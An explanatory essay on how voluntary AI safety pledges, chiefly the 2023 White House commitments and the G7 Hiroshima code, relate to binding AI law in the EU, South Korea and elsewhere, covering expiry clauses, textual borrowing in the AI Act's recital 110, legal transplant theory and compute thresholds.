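# How voluntary AI safety pledges change when another country writes them into binding law

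## What the companies promised, and what makes a promise binding

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public promises that AI companies make to governments about how they will test, secure and label their systems. A company that breaks one faces no legal penalty. In the best-known set, from 2023, leading developers, most of them American, made eight promises to the White House under President Joe Biden. Binding law in the European Union, China, South Korea and India now covers several of the same subjects. Codification means writing an existing practice or promise into binding law, and a legal transplant is a rule or practice that lawmakers copy from one country into the law of another. Some of the foreign duties may be transplants of the American pledges. There is reason to doubt this for others because the European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, more than two years before the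 first White House pledge.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to join the White House's voluntary AI safety pledge, on 21 July 2023. The White House said it aimed to ensure that AI products are safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September. All eight are American except Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British.

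The September document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is short. After a preamble and a sentence on which models count, it has eight items:

1. Red-team models, with internal and external testers, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights.
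4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell when audio or visual content is AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

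The pledges on red-teaming, securing model weights, helping outsiders find flaws, and marking AI-generated content have the closest counterparts in foreign law, so their wording matters most.

Red-teaming means attacking a model or trying to misuse it to find dangerous behaviour. The companies promised to do this for all major public releases covered by the pledge, with help from independent experts. They also promised to give "significant attention" to a list of dangers that includes weapons development, hacking and models that copy themselves. They conceded in the same commitment that evaluating models is still an open scientific problem. They set no pass mark and did not promise to hold back a model that does badly.

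Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, which meant limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, watching for insider threats as they would for their most valuable trade secrets, and storing the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The promise does not cover weights that a company chooses to publish. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the July announcement, and the pledge did not prevent it from doing so again.

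The companies agreed to reward outsiders who responsibly disclose flaws that remain after the companies' own testing, including unsafe behaviour by a model. They could set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounty schemes for ordinary software.

The marking promise covers sound and images but not text. A company can use a watermark (a signal hidden in the content that a detector can find), provenance data (attached records of where the content came from), or both. Each company also promised a tool for checking whether a piece of content came from its system. The promise applies to systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking, so the starting date depends on the company's own progress.

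### Until whose regulations?

In the preamble, the companies "intend" their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The July version had the same condition, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* recorded at the time. Neither version specifies whose regulations would count.

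That hardly mattered in 2023. Now that the EU regulates many of the subjects on the list, a company could argue, rightly or wrongly, that EU law has ended its promise to the US government.

The wording gives the argument some support. The drafters wrote "regulations" without "federal" or "U.S." in front of it, yet they did single out their own government in the item on information sharing, where the companies undertake to engage with governments, "including the U.S. government". The preamble's stated aim, to advance "a generative AI legal and policy regime", also names no country.

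However, the companies made their promise to the White House, which, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Most readers in July 2023 would have taken "regulations" to mean the American rules that were supposed to follow. The clause also seems intended to keep the promise in force until law replaces it, but European law applies only to models on the European market. If it ended the pledge everywhere, American users would have neither the promise nor the law. This is probably the strongest argument on either side, but it is an inference from the clause's purpose, and the wording does not settle the question.

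The clause has other gaps besides jurisdiction. A law has to cover the same issues as the pledge but need not be as strict, so a much weaker law could still end the pledge. It is also unclear whether the pledges expire one at a time or all together. The clause treats "these voluntary commitments" as a group, and a labelling law alone plainly does not cover the whole group. On a very strict reading, the pledges might never end, since no regulator is likely to order a chatbot company to work on early cancer detection. The word "substantially" is presumably there to avoid that result. "Come into force" is ambiguous too. The EU's law entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models only began to apply a year later.

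It is unclear whether a US state law counts as "regulations", as it is for a European law. California passed a law on frontier models, the most capable ones, in 2025. *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the state's choices in implementing that law as important for AI governance nationally and abroad. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order in January 2025. In September 2026 Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and Congress was at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

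The text suggests that a law must be in force and must cover largely the same subjects as the pledges, but it doesn't specify whose law counts. If only federal rules count, the 2023 pledges are still in effect, but if European rules count too, the pledges may have lapsed in August 2025 without anyone announcing it. Nobody has the job of deciding between these readings. Because the companies only stated an intention, one of them could arguably abandon its pledge without waiting for any regulation.

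### The pledges that followed

In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. It overlaps heavily with the White House list, including on red-teaming, protection of weights, reporting of vulnerabilities and marking of content. Governments wrote the code and called on companies to follow it as guidance while governments worked on more lasting rules. They left each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way. This makes the code a more natural basis for other countries' laws than the promises companies made to the White House.

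The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. They mainly promised to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks a company tests for and what it does at each level of risk.

The next White House pledge came from a different administration. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred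 term for AI.

The pledge sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including ensuring that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems found. The pledge is about corporate supervision, and its four layers do not include watermarks or bounties for outside researchers.

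Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It is also less closely tied to future law than the Biden-era text of 2023. The signatories accepted that codifying the measures may eventually make sense, and committed to them regardless. Published accounts mention no expiry condition like the one in the 2023 text.

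The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, may not belong in this group, because no government issued them and it is unclear whether anyone signed them. King Charles III convened AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them in talks that *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes as confidential. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) calls the companies signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no list of signatories. The foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), fits Faisal's account better, because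 it mentions participants who contributed to the principles, including people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings, which are general statements such as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and a call for AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The foundation says it does not aim to "prescribe a regulatory system". In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but argued that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Thesis9 argues that such texts still have some use, because campaigners,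 journalists and regulators can later quote them back at a company.

### The five parts of a legal duty

Having its own pledge quoted back at it can harm a company, but that harm is not a legal sanction. A legal duty needs a party who is bound whether or not they agreed to it, an act that party must perform, a standard by which an outsider can judge whether the party did enough, an authority with the power to check, and a sanction for failure.

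In the EU, for example, developers of general-purpose AI models must give technical documentation to the companies that build on those models. Moore Barlow's *AI Regulation in the UK* (2025) contrasts this duty with the British preference for voluntary codes. The duty binds any provider that places such a model on the EU market, and an annex to the law lists the documents' minimum contents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, enforces the duty. Providers that breach it face a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

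In the sixth White House item, the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The item names a party and an act, and begins to set a standard. But it gives no one the right to demand a missing report, and it sets no consequence for a company that fails to publish one. The promise on weights is weaker, because "appropriately secure" leaves the standard open as well. The amount of work needed to make a pledge binding can therefore differ considerably between items.

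American law offers a partial substitute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Commission has treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in 2023 that breaking the White House commitments could expose a company to such a case. The company would then face an authority and a sanction from outside the pledge, but the offence would be misleading the public. Poor security for model weights would matter only because the company had promised to guard them well, and a competitor that had promised nothing would not face the charge. Such a case might also finally lead to an interpretation of the expiry clause, since a company could argue that its promise had already lapsed.

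The 2026 Joint Commitment has moved some way along the same scale. In early December the companies agreed to dates with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These are definite acts, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that the repercussions, if any, for missing them are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which is the better description while no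 sanction exists.

The foreign laws came with an authority to enforce them and penalties for breaking them. China's Interim Measures have regulated public generative AI services since August 2023, and separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties for the largest models and requires disclosure of AI-generated output. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic media. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the broadest. It places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and extra duties on providers of a "model with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models. Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 as one way to show that they comply with the Act, but those that decline still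 owe the duties in the Act.

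## How a pledge reaches a foreign statute

A foreign law can overlap with an American pledge for several reasons. Its drafters may have used AI companies' own policies as a model, or followed an international text that drew on the pledge. The same experts and companies may have helped write both. Or lawmakers may have looked at the same technology and independently written the same rule.

The best evidence that lawmakers borrowed from a pledge is an express citation to it. Shared wording is nearly as good, especially when the wording is odd, because two committees might independently decide to address bioweapons but are unlikely to make the same punctuation error. If the same people helped draft both texts, they could have carried ideas from one to the other, but their involvement doesn't show that they did, or in which direction. Similarity alone is the weakest evidence, because everyone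 writing AI rules in 2023 had seen ChatGPT and could have reached similar rules independently. Dates mostly help to rule out borrowing, since a rule proposed before the pledge cannot have come from it, although later amendments to the rule might have.

### From the White House to recital 110

The Biden administration wanted its pledges to spread to other countries. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) committed it to working with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The administration had consulted twenty governments while developing the pledges, including those of France, Germany, Italy, India and South Korea, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The G7 already had a suitable project, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it had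 launched in May 2023, according to the advocacy group CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*.

Much of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is the text of the White House pledge with light edits, though it never mentions the White House. Both documents recommend "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws, storage of model weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and safeguards against insiders that match those for "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The G7 paragraph keeps the word "their" from the pledge but leaves out the companies it referred to. The G7 code also keeps the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", which suits a pledge better than guidelines written by governments. Either the G7 drafters worked from the White House text or both groups worked from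 a common draft.

The AI Act then took part of this material from the G7 and put it in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. *Recital 110*, as the European Commission publishes it, describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models and credits part of its list to "international approaches". It does not name these approaches, but readers can identify them from the wording.

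| Danger | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | Same as the G7 |
| Hacking | Systems can "aid vulnerability discovery" | Systems can "enable vulnerability discovery" | Keeps the G7's verb, as "can be enabled" |
| Use of tools | "capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as the G7 |
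| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Adds "or training other models" | Same as the G7 |
| Chain reactions | Absent | Effects on "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same as the G7 |

The missing comma in the first row is the best clue that the EU's text was copied from the G7's. The White House listed design and acquisition as separate steps towards a weapon. The G7 version dropped the comma between them, leaving the meaningless "design acquisition", and the EU's text has the same error. The same passage contains another sign of copying. The G7 worried about lower barriers to entry, "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The EU drafters cut the non-state actors but kept "including for", so weapons development now reads as one of several examples, with the others left unnamed.

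Part of the recital came by another route. Its phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" matches the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British AI safety summit on 1 November 2023. The EU also left out a point that the White House had made and the G7 had kept, that hacking skills have useful defensive applications.

The express reference and shared errors are very strong evidence that the Act borrowed from the G7 code. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiations for the European Parliament, writes that the Act "is inspired by" the code in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But "transplant" may be too strong a word, because the EU had helped to write the text it borrowed from. The European Commission's *Commission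 Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* describes the principles behind the code as the joint work of the EU and the other G7 members. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, likewise finds that the code builds on policies that already existed across the G7. The EU also borrowed only a list of concerns, while the duties are in the Act's articles, which use the EU's own language.

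### How the G7 code got into the negotiations

The G7 code first entered the EU talks as an alternative to binding law. On 18 November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy (2023) circulated a joint paper opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models, large models that other companies build products on. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the Hiroshima principles. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments wanted sanctions only after repeated breaches.

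Ten days later Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, circulated a compromise draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Like the final Act, it combined binding duties with codes of practice. It would have required providers of the most capable models to help the Commission get codes written, "taking into account international approaches".

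The final EU AI Act kept the phrase "international approaches" but gave the attached duty to a different body, the AI Office. Article 56 requires the office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice while taking those approaches into account, and Recital 116 repeats the instruction. This gives foreign pledges an official way into European rules but little weight, since the AI Office can consider a pledge and then reject it.

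### Company policies as a model

The other route starts inside the companies. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes it as a normal way to make safety rules. A company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Governments then bring several companies into a joint pledge, such as the White House or Seoul commitments. What works becomes best practice, and if too few companies follow it, lawmakers can make it compulsory and add to it. Wildeford cites aviation as a precedent, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and American regulators later built formal rules on them. The argument for this order is that a voluntary trial shows whether a rule is workable. Wildeford worries that AI may not have the decades that aviation had to go through this process.

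The EU's Code went through something like this sequence in about two years. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, points out that the Code's second draft would commit signatories to a "Safety and Security Framework" containing "essentially, the core elements" of the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written for themselves. The EU AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "industry best practice" among its influences, along with international approaches and the experience of providers. That is close to an express citation, though it names no company.

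The EU code's drafters had few sources to draw on besides companies' voluntary pledges. The AI Act is a product safety law, and EU product safety law normally leaves technical detail to European standards bodies. Caroli explains that those bodies could not have finished in the twelve months before the duties on models began to apply, and that only a handful of companies knew how to manage such models. About 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary in September 2024. Only 4 per cent were model providers, but providers also had their own workshops with the AI Office, where Caroli expected the real bargaining to happen.

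### Rules that came before the pledges

Some legal duties that seem to come from the pledges companies made in July 2023 predate them. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already required people who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to disclose that the content is artificial. China's rules on "deep synthesis", which require labels on such content, took effect in January 2023.

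The EU's chapter on general-purpose models is a more mixed case. The 2021 draft "barely mentioned" such systems, as Newsday reported. The European Commission (2023) acknowledged that lawmakers had adjusted the proposal as large models became prominent, so American influence is possible. But the Parliament had adopted its own article on foundation models on 14 June 2023, five weeks before the first White House pledge, and that article already called for model evaluation involving independent experts. The pledges therefore came too late to give Europeans the idea of a binding duty to test models, though they could still have influenced the details, which negotiators settled in November and December. New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* (2023) says the negotiators had Biden's executive order on AI and the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam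 Altman, on their minds.

The evidence connecting South Korea's and India's laws to the pledges is weak. The White House consulted both governments in 2023, and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit seven months before its parliament passed the AI Basic Act. Both countries therefore had the opportunity to draw on the pledges, and their laws cover some of the same subjects. Shared wording would be stronger evidence, but it is harder to detect in Korean or Chinese law than in an EU text that exists in English, because translation can remove details such as punctuation.

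### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules outside its borders. In Bradford's account, a company that wants access to the European market often finds it cheaper to follow the EU's strict rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product. Because it has already paid to comply, it may then support similar laws at home. Other governments also copy EU statutes directly.

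Caroli and Aalok Mehta test this explanation in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). They compare nine texts, comprising six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine contain provisions for developers on a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Caroli and Mehta allow that EU policy may have had some influence, but conclude that the texts "evolved together" between late 2023 and 2025. They regard Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first internationally influential document on frontier AI. They also report that EU negotiators used the order's computing threshold as a benchmark. The Council's November draft did contain that figure, though the final Act has a lower one.

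Their other evidence is that many of the same people and organizations were involved in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, publicly backed California's bill SB 1047. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, Bengio began chairing the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after the veto. Many of the same campaign groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some with money from the same philanthropists. So did the same few companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Support for the earlier pledges also overlapped. Inflection AI, which signed the White House pledge, also endorsed the G7's text in the autumn of 2023, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code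 of Conduct*.

This is good evidence that the texts are related, but it does not show who influenced whom. Bengio could have carried ideas from California to Brussels, or held the same views all along and argued for them in both places. It also provides little direct evidence about the White House pledges, which are not among the nine texts. The executive order was not quite first, since the Parliament's article of June 2023 came before it. The conclusion is also convenient for the paper's audience. Caroli and Mehta want the US government to build on the state laws and urge it not to treat them as "importing EU-style rules", which would be a serious charge in Washington in 2026.

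The case for European influence rests partly on ambition. The Commission wanted to lead the world on AI as it had on data protection, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Under the Council's draft, the AI Office would be the first body anywhere with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models, and therefore "an international reference point". These ambitions do not establish influence, and in December 2023 the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act* called the extent of any Brussels effect unknown, including on Biden's order. Caroli made a better argument in 2024, expecting the Code to shape practice "far beyond the European Union" because so many parties were helping to write it and because it would carry more legal weight than the voluntary alternatives. Companies that have built a compliance system for Europe also have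 little reason to build a worse one for other markets.

These positions can be reconciled. The AI Act's list of dangers came largely from the US government through the G7, and the safety framework came from American companies. The EU added the legal obligation, the regulator and the fines. If there is a Brussels effect for frontier AI, it will probably consist of other countries copying those additions.

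### What legal theory predicts

Scholars of comparative law have argued for fifty years about what happens when a country copies a rule from elsewhere. Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, started the argument with *Legal Transplants* (1974). He observed that legal systems constantly copy one another, with Europe's adoption of Roman law as the largest example, and that the copyists often know little about the society the rule came from. They need a text they can get hold of, from a source they respect. If Watson is right, the wording of AI pledges should turn up easily in foreign law, whether or not the country has an AI industry like America's. Recital 110 fits this well, since whoever copied the list did not check what "design acquisition" meant.

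Pierre Legrand replied in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997) that a rule consists of both its words and the meaning that lawyers in a particular culture give them. That meaning cannot move, so only "a meaningless form of words" arrives, and local lawyers give it a meaning of their own. If he is right, identical phrases in AI pledges and statutes will serve different purposes, and shared wording can prove where a text came from but not what it now requires. The list of dangers is already used in two different ways. In the White House version, it guides a company's own testers, who decide how much attention each danger deserves. In the AI Act, it helps a regulator, and ultimately a court, decide what counts as a systemic risk that a company must assess.

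Gunther Teubner took a different view in *Legal Irritants* (1998), using the example of good faith, a principle familiar from German contract law that an EU directive on consumer contracts had brought into British law. Teubner expected the principle to irritate the existing law and set off changes that nobody had planned, without British courts either absorbing or rejecting it. By the same reasoning, a borrowed AI practice will force the host country to rearrange its own institutions. In the EU this happened even before the law passed. National authorities police ordinary products there, but the Council concluded in its draft that rules on general-purpose models would need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", and proposed the AI Office. The Code is another improvisation, standing in for technical standards that did not exist.

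In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard tried to measure whether borrowed law works. They separated 49 countries into those that had developed their legal systems internally and those that had received them from abroad. They then divided the receivers, counting a country as receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the basic principles. They combined five measures into an index of how well law works in practice: the effectiveness of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or go back on its contracts.

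Receptive countries scored higher than unreceptive ones, and how a country received the law mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French, German or Scandinavian. The proposed explanation is that a law goes unused without demand for it. When people want a law and understand it, they use it, and courts and lawyers get better at applying it.

The study covers whole legal systems, mostly received long ago, and its scores depend heavily on surveys, so its findings may not hold for a single rule on model weights. They still suggest fairly clearly that duties that grew out of American company practice should work best where regulators and local developers understand that practice and lawmakers have adapted it. The EU and South Korea are reasonably well placed. The prospects are worse for countries that adopt the finished text later without having helped write it, and Caroli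 and Mehta note that voices from the global South were conspicuously absent while these texts were being developed.

### Three attempts that stalled

Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom each planned to move from voluntary promises to binding law. None appears to have done so by late 2026. Caroli and Mehta's comparison, which runs to June 2026, includes no statute from any of them.

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy. In September 2023 it added a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative systems, which covers adversarial testing and ways of detecting AI-generated audio and images. Cohere signed both this code and the White House pledge. Unlike the White House pledge, the code names the law it was meant to precede, describing its measures as applying in advance of regulation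 under AIDA. Critics objected that AIDA left most of the substance to later regulations, and the government proposed long amendments. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, which ended the bill and left the code without the law it was written to precede. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefit.

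Australia came closest to copying a voluntary text into law. In September 2024 the government published a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails", and on the same day proposed ten mandatory ones for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The first nine in each list were nearly identical. The mandatory list replaced the tenth, consulting stakeholders, with a conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets the rules. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had worked out whether existing laws left any gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 then dropped the mandatory guardrails as a separate scheme and relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to monitor risks.

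The British plan was the most directly connected to the companies' pledges. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within a year to give the companies' voluntary agreements legal force, but it did not do so. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that would also address the dispute over training AI on copyrighted work.

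These plans failed because political demand for them ran out as governments came to see AI more as a source of growth and, in Britain's case, worried about displeasing Washington. Watson's theory is not much help here, because none of the plans failed over the difficulty of transferring the words. Australia already had nine of its ten rules written. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard used demand to explain why some laws work badly after a country adopts them. In these three countries, a lack of demand seems to have stopped the plans before they became law.

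## Who is bound: from a list of signatories to a class defined by law

Lawmakers who passed binding rules had to describe the class of companies covered clearly enough for a company that had never spoken to the regulator to tell whether it belonged. The drafters of the pledges could avoid this problem because a pledge binds only the companies that sign it. The White House, for example, could list the fifteen companies its pledge covered.

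### Two scope clauses

The pledges did contain a rough description of what they covered. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to powerful new ones. The July 2023 White House text covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as part of that frontier. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the best one the signatory had already produced. The drafters probably made this change because several September signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were unlikely to overtake GPT-4 and would have committed to almost nothing under the July wording.

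According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien), the July text stood out for its explicit focus on frontier models. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this focus excluded any new model only as capable as GPT-4 and, apparently, narrower systems.

Neither clause would work as a legal test. "Overall more powerful" has no unit, and a model can be better than its rivals at programming and worse at biology. "Current" could mean as of July 2023, which would cover nearly every leading model since, or as of the day of release, which would exempt a model that only matches the best on the market. Under the September version, two companies could release identical models and only one would have to run the promised tests, because the other already had a stronger model. In both versions the company makes the comparison itself. That is tolerable in a promise,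 but a regulator who wants to fine a company needs a test that both sides could have applied beforehand.

### Executive Order 14110 and the first threshold

Governments turned to training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³), or roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the model will exceed a threshold.

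President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used such a threshold only as a stand-in. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) first defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards.

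Nobody could apply that definition mechanically, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied temporary ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also covered computing clusters with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

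Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The order used a 1950 law on industrial production for national defence to make reporting compulsory on two subjects covered by the White House pledges, but it did not require models to pass any test. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 and had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

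The order set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP without explaining why. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the order applied to models trained with at least about five times as much compute, which mostly did not exist yet. The July pledge covered roughly the same group, models beyond the current frontier, but there is no evidence that the drafters derived the threshold from the pledge.

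### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, low enough to include GPT-4. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the aim was to capture the most advanced models. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the fuller reasoning and describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data also counts, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

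Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the recital explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This keeps the pledge's idea of a frontier but also covers models that only match the most advanced ones, which closes the gap CNAS had noticed. Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this definition.

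The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to prove this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, the Commission weighs factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

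Providers of ordinary general-purpose models form a much larger class below this one. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the threshold for these models at 10²³ FLOP, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Their providers must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but do not have to assess systemic risks.

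### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the main case outside Europe. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three tracks: transparency, which includes labelling; safety for frontier models; and broader duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a single system can fall into both the safety and high-impact tracks.

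Article 32 sets the frontier duties, requiring operators of "high-performance AI" to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also submit the results to the government, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Parliament left the compute threshold to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which chose 10²⁶ FLOP for the enforcement decree, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports.

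A system above the Korean compute threshold falls into the class only if it meets two further conditions. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says that the system must use cutting-edge technology and that its risks must be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights. Under the European rule, a company above the threshold is covered unless it successfully argues that it should not be. Neither Korean condition is quantified, so the law retains some of the vagueness of the pledges. The high threshold fits the ministry's "minimum regulation" approach, described in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, but that approach does not explain why danger should begin at 10²⁶.

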